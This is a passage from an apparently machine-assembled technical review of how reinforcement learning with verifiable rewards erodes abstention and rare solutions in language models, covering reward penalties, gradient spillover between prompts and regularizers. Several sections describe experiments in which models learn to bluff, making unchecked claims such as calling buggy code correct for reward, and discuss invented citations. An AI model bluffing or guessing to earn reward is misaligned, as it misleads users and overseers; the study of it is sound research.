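If each group contained enough rollouts for every response to appear in exact proportion to its probability, no update would miss a rare solution by chance. The ordinary policy gradient would still favour the common solution. The natural gradient corrects that but, as the earlier comparison showed, removes abstention faster. More samples and better updates only bring the policy closer to an optimum with almost no abstention.

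**Abstention earns as much as a right answer.** The last column of the table covers this case. Abstention rises to 7.1%, exactly like the rare correct solution, because the objective now treats them alike. (Such a reward would be unwise. If the model could never improve on being right 65% of the time, the optimum with β = 0.1 would abstain 64% of the time.)

If every response to a question earns 0, including abstention, all the multipliers are 1 and the optimum is the starting policy, so abstention stays at 5%. GRPO also gets no reward signal from such a question, so if abstention falls, the most likely cause is updates on other prompts. This case can't arise for rare correct solutions, because by definition the checker would reward them.

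**Abstention earns the full reward, but the policy rarely produces it.** This is the only case in which abstention disappears for the same reason as a rare solution. Suppose "I don't know" earns 1 in the four-response example and training uses the ordinary average update without a KL penalty. After ten steps with η = 1, its probability falls from 5% to 2.9%, even though it is higher than 5% at the optimum in the table. Without the reward, it falls to 1.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the early loss on this prompt would therefore happen even if abstention earned the full reward.

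This partly supports the common-mechanism argument. When a response is very rare, its own reward hardly affects its probability, which falls mostly because the common correct answer becomes more likely. But this happens on prompts that the model usually gets right, where it doesn't need to abstain. When guesses usually fail and no correct answer dominates, the difference in reward between abstaining and guessing determines whether abstention becomes more or less likely.

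Abstention can also be too rare to learn even when it is well rewarded. A run of 100 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt produces 51,200 responses. At a starting abstention rate of 2%, about 1,000 of these would be abstentions, which is plenty to learn from. At a rate of one in 100,000, the run would probably contain none. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that supervised training on abstention before reinforcement learning can, if applied carefully, help models abstain in more of the cases that call for it. This is consistent with a shortage of examples sometimes being the obstacle.

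### Changing the penalty during training

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether reward has this much influence over a real model by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a ternary reward and varying only the penalty λ. They prompted the model to give a number, or "I don't know" if it wasn't sure, and deducted λ points for a wrong or unreadable answer.

Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of its attempts at the training problems. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. The researchers chose two penalties below this value and two above it, ran 100 steps of GRPO at each, and tested the models on 500 held-out problems:

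| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Expected reward for answering at the start | Abstention after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | +0.53 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | +0.14 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | −0.18 | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | −2.10 | at least 99% (both runs) |

At the highest penalty, abstention rose from 2% of responses to almost all of them. Being rare at the start therefore isn't enough to make abstention disappear, at least when the model abstains often enough for the reward to reinforce it. The trained model abstained far too often to be useful, including on every problem that the untrained version had solved in all eight attempts.

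The model got better at maths in the run at λ = 2.93, which explains why it kept answering, apparently against the prediction. Answering had a negative expected reward at the start, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed 75%, making the expected reward positive. Abstaining on hard problems could alone have raised accuracy that far, but accuracy also rose at λ = 0.59, where the model hardly abstained, from 71% to 79% by step 40 in one run. At λ = 9.38, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed for answering to have a positive expected reward. By step 80, the training samples in both runs contained almost no answers.

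These runs provide less evidence about the loss of abstention than the contrast in the table suggests. Abstention started at 2%, so it could hardly fall, and with 500 test problems the difference between 1% and 3% may be noise. None of the runs used a binary reward, for which λ would be 0. The two middle penalties had one run each, and every problem had an answer. The experiment mainly tests whether reward can create abstention, and it clearly can. To test whether training destroys it, researchers would have to start from a model that abstains often and sensibly, then train copies of it with and without a reward for abstaining.

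The same paper has some evidence that reward can destroy a related behaviour even when that behaviour is common. In a logic task, the model gave an honest verdict about 99% of the time, but this rate fell to zero when an uncheckable claim earned sufficiently more reward.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that rewards explain guessing. They argue that false answers follow from the architecture of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. On their account, a transformer always continues the text in whatever way best fits the patterns it has learned, and it can't decline to respond without an external mechanism. They conclude that rewards can change the style of its guesses but can't stop it from guessing.

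Taken literally, this is wrong. "I don't know" is an ordinary sequence of tokens, and at λ = 9.38 a small transformer learned to produce it on nearly every problem without any external module. Ackermann and Emanuilov make a better argument when they say that a model can learn abstention as a pattern but can't tell when it is warranted. The GSM8K runs give this some support, since at the highest penalty the model abstained on easy and hard problems alike.

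At λ = 2.93, however, the model abstained somewhat selectively, on 11% of the problems that the untrained model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest. It still answered most of the hard problems, but a model with no usable signal of its own uncertainty shouldn't show a difference that large. Ackermann and Emanuilov also cite their own system, which checks each claim against a structured knowledge base and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. In their tests, it prevented every false answer. This is good evidence that an external check can work, but it doesn't rule out changing the reward as another solution.

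In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) makes the more empirical objection that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of false answers but don't separate the two in an experiment. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 requests for legal, scientific and medical citations. Some concerned well-known works, others concerned real but obscure ones, and for the rest no correct citation existed. Across twelve checkpoints of open models, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the training stages that follow text prediction) to 56.7% after it.

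The increase seems to support the incentive account, but a more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi preregistered that invention would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't, even after three more checkpoints brought the total to fifteen. The increase was largest when the prompt asked for citations. Rewarding answers that look well sourced could explain this, but so could simple instruction-following. Post-training also included supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the rise isn't specific to RLVR.

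Naboulsi concludes that an experiment that changes the reward during training would be needed to prove that the reward is responsible. The GSM8K runs are such an experiment for abstention. The model, problems and algorithm stayed the same, and changing the penalty moved abstention from a few per cent to 99%. This establishes that reward can control abstention in one small model, but not that binary rewards caused the low abstention of any released model, since developers changed many other things as well.

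### Does entropy collapse point to a common cause?

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy term, using a fixed coefficient of −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A negative coefficient lowers entropy and a positive one keeps it higher. They compared the average log-probability per token of correct and wrong responses.

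Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both became more probable and the gap between them shrank, so the model was more confident but its confidence was a weaker sign of correctness. Both effects were strongest with a coefficient of −0.001 and weakest with 0.002, and the runs ranked in the same order by severity of entropy collapse. If narrowing the output distribution makes a model overconfident, and overconfident models abstain less, then the process that removes rare solutions might also remove abstention.

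Jin and colleagues describe the relation between entropy and calibration only as a potential correlation. Their evidence is in one respect stronger than that, because they set the entropy coefficient themselves and calibration changed with it. But part of the result follows from the definition of entropy. The average log-probability per token of a model's own samples is roughly the negative of its average entropy, so when entropy falls, responses must become more probable whether or not the model's judgement has got worse.

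The narrower gap could partly have the same cause, since log-probabilities can't rise above zero. Suppose correct responses move from −0.30 to −0.06 per token and wrong ones from −0.50 to −0.10. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04, but a threshold between the two averages separates them as before. Deciding when to abstain depends on being able to tell likely successes from likely failures. How often a correct response gets a higher probability than a wrong one would measure this ability better than the size of the gap does.

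Calibration also has a different meaning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where a base model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. The paper's theorem implies that a model that never states a falsehood must be poorly calibrated in this sense. A model can therefore abstain either more or less often as it drifts from the base model's calibration.

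Overconfidence could still be harmful when abstention is rewarded. Suppose λ = 1 and the model answers one type of question correctly 40% of the time, so it should abstain. If training leads it to act as though it had an 80% chance of being right, it will answer and lose points on average. Entropy collapse may reduce abstention in this way, and may also reduce it on new questions for which the model hasn't learned from rewards what to do. Under a binary reward, however, better calibration wouldn't help, because a model that correctly judges its chance to be 40% still earns more by answering.

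The correlation is compatible with a shared contributing cause, but it isn't evidence that abstention and rare solutions disappear for the same reason, particularly as Jin and colleagues didn't report abstention. A small extension of their design could test the link by training with a binary reward, holding entropy at its starting level in half the runs, and counting abstentions on questions the model can't answer. If abstention fell equally in both halves, the reward would be the likelier cause. If it persisted only in the runs that maintained entropy, the shared mechanism would matter more than the optimum calculation suggests.

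## How training on answerable questions changes behaviour on others

Unanswerable questions produce no update of their own under a binary reward. The ordinary RLVR runs by Shi and colleagues included no unanswerable questions, yet the models abstained on them less often afterwards. Updates on answerable questions must have changed that behaviour through the weights all prompts share. This is spillover, a change in behaviour on one prompt caused by a training update on another.

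### How an update on one prompt moves another

Let h_j be the probability that the model answers prompt j instead of abstaining, and x_j = log(h_j/(1 − h_j)) the log-odds of answering. The rollouts on another prompt i push the weights along ∇x_i, the direction that raises the log-odds of answering prompt i fastest. The strength of the push, P_i, is the total advantage of the rollouts that answered. For a small step with learning rate η, the log-odds on prompt j change by

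Δx_j ≈ η Σ_i P_i ⟨∇x_i, ∇x_j⟩.

The sum runs over the prompts in the batch. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, making the model more likely to answer prompt i also makes it more likely to answer prompt j. If it is zero, prompt j is unaffected, and if it is negative, the model becomes more likely to abstain on prompt j. Prompt j can be affected even if it isn't in the batch and earns no reward.

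Suppose a model has only three weights. The log-odds of answering an answerable question A are w₁ + w₂ plus a constant, and those of answering an unanswerable question U are w₁ + w₃ plus another constant. The gradients are (1, 1, 0) for A and (1, 0, 1) for U, so the inner product of A's gradient with itself is 2 and with U's gradient is 1. An update on A therefore moves the log-odds of answering U half as far as those of answering A, through the shared weight w₁.

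Suppose the model starts by abstaining on 10% of its attempts at A and 60% of its attempts at U. Its answers to A are right 60% of the time, and training uses only A, with groups of eight, a binary reward, η = 0.5 and no division by the standard deviation. The average updates have this effect:

| | Abstention on A | Abstention on U |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 60% |
| After 1 step | 7% | 55% |
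| After 10 steps | 2% | 39% |

Abstention on U falls by 21 percentage points although U never appeared in training. The drop is larger in percentage points than the drop on A because a given change in log-odds moves a probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. Abstention on U would have stayed at 60% with no shared weight and risen to 78% with an inner product of −1.

Training on some problems can also eliminate rare correct solutions to others. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa et al., 2026) applies the same first-order argument to a model's chance of solving each problem. Two problems interfere negatively if a small update that improves success on one tends to reduce it on the other. The paper uses this to explain why training directly for pass@k can lower pass@1, since it gives extra weight to hard problems, which may interfere with the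 rest. Negative interference could also explain why training on solved problems can harm pass@256 on held-out ones, which the overtraining account leaves unexplained.

Spillover from training on other problems probably suppresses abstention more than it suppresses an unusual proof. Unusual methods differ between problems, so updates on many problems may partly cancel in their effect on any one method. "I don't know" is the same short phrase for every problem, and under a binary reward, training on each answerable problem tends to lower its probability.

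*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows how strong a push common to many problems can become in label-free reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. In the paper's mathematical model of N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while a parameter shared by all the problems receives the signal from every one of them.

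Ding tested this on a small transformer that compares the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. An ordinary version often collapsed to giving the same answer to every input. He built another version so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its preference, which removed the shared direction. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when he added a shared bias to the output. This is good causal evidence that a shared direction can carry a change to every prompt, but the reward was unlike a real checker and the experiments used no pretrained language models.

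The formula describes one small step. It is less reliable for forecasting a whole run because the inner products can change as the network learns. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that they stayed fairly stable in an image-recognition example. In some of Ding's networks they changed a great deal, and forecasts from the initial network were right about collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

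### A claim that pays without being checked

Bottman and Oblomkov measured how training on one kind of prompt affected behaviour on another in code and logic tasks. In these tasks, a model can give an honest verdict or make an unsupported claim that earns a reward, so training could erode the honest verdicts.

In the code task, the model reads a specification and a Python function. It can call the function correct without giving a reason, or call it buggy and supply an input that exposes the bug. Tests can't prove that a function has no bugs, so the answer "correct" earns a reward of b = 0.3 on every program, including the buggy ones. The answer "buggy" earns r if the supplied input exposes a bug, and 0 otherwise. For example, one function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression but multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n =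 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so this input would earn r. Calling the function correct would be wrong but certain to earn 0.3.

In the logic task, the model must decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. Answering "derivable" earns a reward of 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 without one. Answering "underivable" earns r if the model also gives a valid list of everything that does follow, and 0 if the list is wrong. Each underivable problem is a copy of a derivable one with a single condition changed, so the two look much alike.

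If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and earns r when it does, its average reward is pr, while the bluff earns b. Honest behaviour should therefore persist when pr/b is above 1, a condition that restates Chow's rule. For the easier logic task, p was 0.77 before reinforcement learning, so r had to exceed 0.78. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the honest verdict at or below 20%, the level that Bottman and Oblomkov count as a collapse.

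That comparison ignores the prompts on which the unchecked claim is true. Training on correct programs rightly reinforces "correct", but through the shared weights it also makes the model likelier to call buggy programs correct. Allowing for this, a step makes the model more honest on average when

p̃ r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s W_o c / (W_t b).

In words, an honest attempt must be worth more than the bluff by a margin that offsets the pull from the other prompts. The symbols have these meanings:

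- p̃ is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards prompts on which the model still gives both verdicts.
- W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is on the prompts at stake (buggy programs) and on the other prompts (correct programs). Each prompt adds h(1 − h), where h is now the probability of the honest verdict, "buggy" or "underivable".
- c is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on the other prompts.
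- s is the coupling. It compares how far updates on the other prompts move the verdict on the prompts at stake with how far updates on the prompts at stake do.

For the Qwen2.5 coding model, s was 0.89, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and c equals b, so κ is about 0.92. An honest attempt therefore has to earn about 0.58 on average, instead of just over 0.30, for the first steps to favour honesty.

In the easier logic task, the coupling before reinforcement learning was 1.03 (standard error 0.07), meaning that an update on a derivable problem moved the verdict on an underivable one about as far as an update on another underivable problem did. The model could distinguish the two kinds of problem almost perfectly, yet its verdicts on both shifted together, as if they shared one adjustable bias.

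### The early dip

Under this condition, a run with pr/b slightly above 1 should first become less honest and then recover. As the model settles on answers to the other prompts, the samples within nearly every group for those prompts have the same verdict, so W_o shrinks and the pull away from honesty weakens. In the easier logic task, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

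The dip was much deeper in the code task. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 coding model, which called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct before reinforcement learning:

| Ratio pr/b | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Buggy called buggy, last evaluation | Correct called correct, last evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
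| 1.25, buggy programs only | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

The last evaluation was at step 100, except in the run that used only buggy programs, which stopped at step 30. At a ratio of 1.25, the model found almost no bugs between steps 20 and 60 and was still recovering at the end.

To test whether correct programs caused the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov removed them from the training set. At step 10 the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when correct programs were included. But the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 42% by step 10, 2% by step 20 and zero by step 30.

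This run is the closest parallel to losing abstention on questions absent from training. The correct programs earned no reward and produced no updates, but the model stopped behaving correctly on them within 30 steps. However, this is only one run, and it had about twice as many buggy programs per batch as the comparison run.

The last row of the table shows the same effect when the reward for honesty is too high. The training set included correct programs, but the push towards "buggy" outweighed the training signal from those programs, and the model called more than half of them buggy. The measured couplings had put the ceiling for this reward at a ratio of about 2.2. The other coding model, Phi-3.5-mini, also stayed close to its starting level on correct programs at a ratio of 2 and got worse at 3.

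In ordinary RLVR, abstention is less likely to recover from such a dip. Answerable questions also push abstention down less once the model nearly always answers them. In the three-weight example, this push had shrunk by more than three-quarters after ten steps. But if no unanswerable question earns a reward, nothing pushes abstention back up, so the early drop remains.

### Practice can rescue an honest verdict

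Each update should favour the bluff when the ratio is below 1, yet some runs recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov suspected that training was improving the honest attempts. To test this, they compared the checker with a random reward, which honest verdicts received with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but the random reward did not increase as the model improved.

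At a ratio of 0.95 in the easier logic task, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate of honest attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, which raised the effective ratio above 1. Across the nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed. Five of the checker runs stayed honest or became honest again, two were undecided and two collapsed.

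Honest attempts can therefore become dominant if they improve before they become too rare for the model to practise. This suggests a schedule that starts with a large reward, r, and lowers it later. The first phase raises the success rate, p_t, and lets the model converge on the other prompts, which removes most of their early influence. The designer can then lower r as long as p_t r/b stays above 1.

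In the easier logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas runs that used the lower ratio from the start had dipped to between 6% and 48%. After a high-ratio phase with the lottery, the model dipped to 29% before recovering to 83%, so the improvement in its attempts seems to matter as well as the high ratio.

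The benefit was larger in a harder logic task with longer proofs. Three runs that followed the schedule never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs that used the lower reward throughout fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. However, all three scheduled runs started from the same pretrained copy, so the first phase has been tried only once at each difficulty.

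In the harder task, that first phase gave a verdict a reward of 1 if it came with a valid proof or a valid list, and 0 if it was unsupported. Bottman and Oblomkov call this phase sharpening because it raised the success rate of honest attempts, from 77% to 86% in the easier task and from 66% to 77% in the harder one. The model stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout these runs. Reinforcing what a model already does well therefore need not remove an honest verdict, even when the coupling between the two kinds of prompt is close to 1. The honest verdict was already common and earned a reward, two advantages that abstention usually lacks in RLVR.

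### Does the knowledge survive?

A model that always outputs "derivable" may have lost the internal distinction between the two kinds of problem, or it may still have the distinction but no longer express it in its answers. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it was 99% accurate, and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models from the easier logic task.

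The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random derivable problem above a random underivable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the collapsed models it was between 0.92 and 0.99. With its original cutoff, however, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. Training had moved their scores towards "derivable" without merging the two groups, as one would expect if it had mostly shifted a shared bias.

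The result rules out the explanation that the collapse happened because training erased the difference from the activations. It doesn't show that the model still uses the information, or that ordinary training would bring the honest verdict back. The lasting collapses left at most 3% honest verdicts, so the reward had little to reinforce. The Countdown test that supplied the opening of each solution gives stronger evidence that an ability survived, because the model completed the solutions itself.

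Supervised fine-tuning provides a closer parallel to abstention. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary question answering, which made it much less likely to admit ignorance on questions with false premises. Probes fitted before the fine-tuning still separated answerable from unanswerable questions afterwards, and the lost behaviour largely returned after 60 updates on examples of honest responses. However, the probes might succeed on such questions by detecting implausible premises, and a model that can spot a false premise may still be unable to tell which facts it doesn't know.

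### From verdicts to abstention

The verdict experiments support spillover as a mechanism, but they apply to abstention only by analogy. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately used a reward that favoured bluffing, and the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Most of the thresholds rest on one or two runs, and every code run used a single random seed. The logic and code models also gave their verdict at the start of the response, which makes its gradient easy to isolate. A reasoning model may decide whether to abstain only after thousands of tokens, and training can change the reasoning before that decision. The trained model that assumed there were 18 numbers in the erased-number problem seems to have acquired, or kept, a habit of assuming missing information, which the log-odds of a single verdict may not capture.

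The roles are reversed in the paper's own abstention experiment, which trained on GSM8K with a ternary reward. There, "I don't know" gets a fixed reward, while an attempt to answer may fail. Training increasingly favours answering, because the average reward for answers rises as the model becomes more accurate. The runs used only one class of prompts, so they don't test spillover between answerable and unanswerable questions.

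Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training on one kind of question changes abstention on another. They trained models only on mathematics problems, and ordinary RLVR also reduced abstention on the factual questions in SelfAware. When they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable mathematics problems on which "I don't know" earned the reward, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the SelfAware questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70%, compared with 1% for each model after ordinary RLVR.

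Qwen2.5-7B still solved 88% of GSM8K problems, so it hadn't started abstaining on everything. But the experiment doesn't show how many answerable factual questions it now declined. The improvement on SelfAware could come from better judgement, a general tendency to say "I don't know" outside mathematics, or both.

Spillover could also help explain why the measured losses differ so much between experiments. The push from a training prompt is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model abstains on that prompt. The push is therefore about 90 times weaker if the model abstains on one attempt in a thousand, as it might when the prompt doesn't offer "I don't know", than if it abstains on one in ten. That fits the loss of only one or two points in the Tülu 3 models, although those runs differed in many other ways. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the clear-cut reward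 itself had an undue influence on how the model handled uncertain questions, which is compatible with spillover but doesn't show how the reward had that effect.

*UCPO* (2026), a paper on training models to express uncertainty, reports that plain GRPO left a model with no correct abstentions on any of the AbstentionBench subsets tested. These included clinical cases with too little information and science questions with necessary context removed. Spillover from training on answerable questions would produce this result, but the result would also occur if the model had hardly ever abstained before training.

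The closest measurements of this mechanism are for a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the inner-product account to explain why models trained to refuse toxic prompts also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Researchers could make the same measurement for abstention by computing the coupling between answerable and unanswerable questions before training. If the coupling is near 1, abstention should decline on both kinds of question together. If it is near zero, a decline on unanswerable questions would suggest another cause, such as a change in the reasoning.

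Spillover can also make a model abstain too much. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which included unanswerable questions in training, reports a modest rise in needless abstention on answerable ones. Che and colleagues found a far more severe effect when they penalised errors: the model stopped answering hundreds of questions that it could still solve.

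## Regularizers: which ones can keep a rare behaviour alive

A regularizer is an extra term or rule that limits how a policy changes as it is trained for higher reward. Researchers have proposed many for RLVR, mostly to stop pass@k from falling. Some keep the choice of tokens random, others spread probability among rewarded responses, and others keep the policy close to an earlier model. Any of these may preserve a rare correct solution without preserving "I don't know". That answer scores zero under a binary reward, and it is often needed on prompts that never appear in training.

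In the studies of these methods discussed below, only Che and colleagues measured abstention, and they trained with the usual KL penalty, not the alternatives. The other studies report accuracy, pass@k or some measure of diversity, so we can only infer their relevance to abstention from how each method works.

The most useful comparison is by Plyusov and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several regularizers and eight rollouts per prompt. The last column averages scores on benchmarks of instruction following, logic and graduate-level science.

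| Training | Maths pass@1 (%) | Maths pass@256 (%) | Other pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 | 59.9 |
| GRPO, usual KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 | 68.3 |

Every variant improved on plain GRPO at pass@256. But lowering the learning rate alone recovered about five of the six points that GRPO lost in mathematics, so some of a regularizer's benefit may come from changing the model less. Outside mathematics, all the trained models stayed below the base model. Those results are closer to the case of abstention because the prompts are unlike the training data, but pass@256 can't detect abstention.

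### Keeping tokens random

An entropy bonus adds τH to the objective, where H is the entropy of the next-token choice and τ sets the strength. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive its effect on each token. The bonus pulls the logit of a token with probability p_i by an amount proportional to

−p_i (log p_i + H).

This formula depends only on the token's probability and the overall entropy, H. If H = 1, a token with probability 0.001 gets an upward pull of 0.0059, whether it begins "I don't know" or a spelling mistake.

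Much of the entropy that the bonus rewards comes from wrong responses. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split a policy's entropy over whole responses to a prompt into

H = h(ρ) + ρ H_correct + (1 − ρ) H_wrong,

where ρ is the accuracy and h(ρ) is the entropy of the two-way outcome, right or wrong. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of the correct ones. Suppose the values are 80 and 20. Raising accuracy from 30% to 70% then lowers total entropy by 24, even if the correct responses remain just as varied. An entropy bonus resists this change, although nothing of value has disappeared.

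That may be why entropy bonuses have mixed results. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that a bonus for unlikely responses helped on Countdown but did worse than plain GRPO on MATH500. Penalizing unlikely responses had the opposite effects. They attribute the difference to the number of valid solutions per problem, which is high in Countdown and low in MATH500. A bonus large enough to help abstention would also raise the probability of many other unlikely continuations, most of them useless.

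Raising the upper clipping limit is more selective because it mainly helps unlikely tokens in correct responses. It kept entropy up in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the limit and also replaces groups whose rewards are all equal. In the experiments by Plyusov and colleagues, DAPO's pass@256 in mathematics was about five points above GRPO's for two Qwen models but nearly six points below it for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that the higher limit made training crash for a Llama model on mathematics.

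The upper limit restricts only tokens with a positive advantage. Under a binary reward, an abstention's advantage is negative in a mixed group and zero in any other, so raising this limit doesn't directly help it. Raising the limit would help if abstention earned a reward. The lower limit determines how far an abstention's probability can fall. Some of the schedules that Chen, Shi and colleagues propose loosen the lower limit for unlikely tokens late in training, to bring entropy back down. This would let a rare abstention lose probability faster.

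Cui and colleagues traced entropy collapse to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, and proposed restricting updates on the tokens that contribute most to it. These include likely tokens in correct responses and unlikely tokens in wrong ones, because the product of two negative deviations from the mean is positive. Covariance-based clipping could therefore block some of the updates that suppress a rare abstention, but it would protect an unlikely mistake in the same way.

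### Spreading probability among rewarded responses

F-GRPO, the method that Plyusov and colleagues propose, gives less weight to prompts the model already solves. If X of the N rollouts in a group are correct, it multiplies every advantage in the group by

(1 − X/N)^γ.

With eight rollouts and the paper's recommended starting value of γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.94 when one rollout is correct, 0.71 when four are, and 0.35 when seven are. Like the overtraining account, the method is based on the view that updates on mostly solved prompts are the most likely to narrow the policy.

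F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, matching plain GRPO at 32 rollouts per prompt with a quarter as many rollouts. In all nine combinations of model and algorithm, the weighting raised pass@256 in mathematics, by 3.9 points on average, without lowering average pass@1. On Qwen2.5-7B, the log-probability of correct responses that were rare in the base model fell by 0.46 per token under F-GRPO, compared with 0.68 under plain GRPO.

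The multiplier leaves the sign of each advantage unchanged, so an abstention in a mixed group still loses probability. The downward update shrinks by about two-thirds when seven of eight rollouts are correct, but by only 6% when one is. F-GRPO therefore protects abstention least on hard prompts, where it is most likely to be appropriate. Weaker updates on easy prompts might still reduce spillover to unanswerable ones. The maze experiments, where each maze had only one accepted path, provide some evidence of a benefit across prompts. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 raised final pass@1 on unseen mazes from 66–76% to 74–94%, depending on group size.

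Lochab and colleagues instead define an ideal policy, which gives every correct response the same probability and everything else none. They favour it partly because it is robust. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over four correct methods and one becomes unusable, it still succeeds 75% of the time. A policy that uses one method 97% of the time could drop to 3% if that method became unusable.

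Their training method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO, unrelated to the method of the same name for expressing uncertainty), adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct responses. It shifts advantage from the more likely correct rollouts to the less likely ones, while keeping their total advantage the same. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, UCPO raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME by up to ten points and the diversity of equations in correct responses by up to 45%.

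Under a binary reward, this ideal policy never abstains. Counting "I don't know" as correct wouldn't fix this, because the ideal policy would then give it the same probability as each correct solution method on every prompt. If the model could always solve a problem and there were four correct methods, it would still abstain on 20% of its attempts.

Differential smoothing changes the reward according to how likely the base model was to produce a response. In its basic form, a correct response earns

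1 − γ log π_base(y),

and a wrong one still earns 0. Since log π_base is negative, rarer correct responses earn more. Combined with the usual KL penalty of strength β, this changes the optimal ratio between two correct responses from its starting value ρ₀ to ρ₀^(1 − γ/β). In the earlier four-response example, the common solution started out 12 times as likely as the rare one. With γ equal to half of β, the optimal ratio is about 3.5, and with γ equal to β the two are equally likely.

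Gai and colleagues also describe a version that adds the log-probability of a wrong response to its reward, so that unlikely mistakes score worse than likely ones. A binary checker marks abstention as wrong, so with γ = 0.1, "I don't know" at 5% would score −0.30 and the wrong answer at 30% would score −0.12. In real text, length also matters, because longer responses have lower probabilities. The method with the best pass@256 in the comparison above could therefore be worse for abstention than plain GRPO.

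The conditional KL penalty in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* can also keep the mix of correct responses close to that of an earlier model. It penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses. Over 20 epochs of training, it allowed higher accuracy than the usual penalty at similar levels of diversity among correct responses. Accuracy was higher because the policy could drop everything the checker rejects, including abstention.

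### Why the usual KL penalty fades

A penalty for moving away from a reference model can protect unrewarded behaviour, because it covers all of the reference model's responses. The penalty's effect on a behaviour that has become rare depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

Treat abstaining or answering on one prompt as a binary choice. Let p be the abstention rate and v = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, with p₀ and v₀ the values for the reference model. The usual KL penalty on this choice is

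KL(policy‖reference) = p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Its derivative with respect to p is v − v₀. Training adjusts log-odds, and p changes with v at the rate p(1 − p), so the penalty's derivative with respect to v is

p(1 − p)(v − v₀).

As abstention disappears, the gap v − v₀ grows in size only logarithmically, while the factor p(1 − p) shrinks in proportion to p, so the pull back towards the reference goes to zero. An entropy bonus on the same choice gives an upward pull of −p(1 − p)v, which goes to zero in the same way.

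The mass-covering KL penalty swaps the two distributions:

KL(reference‖policy) = p₀ log(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)).

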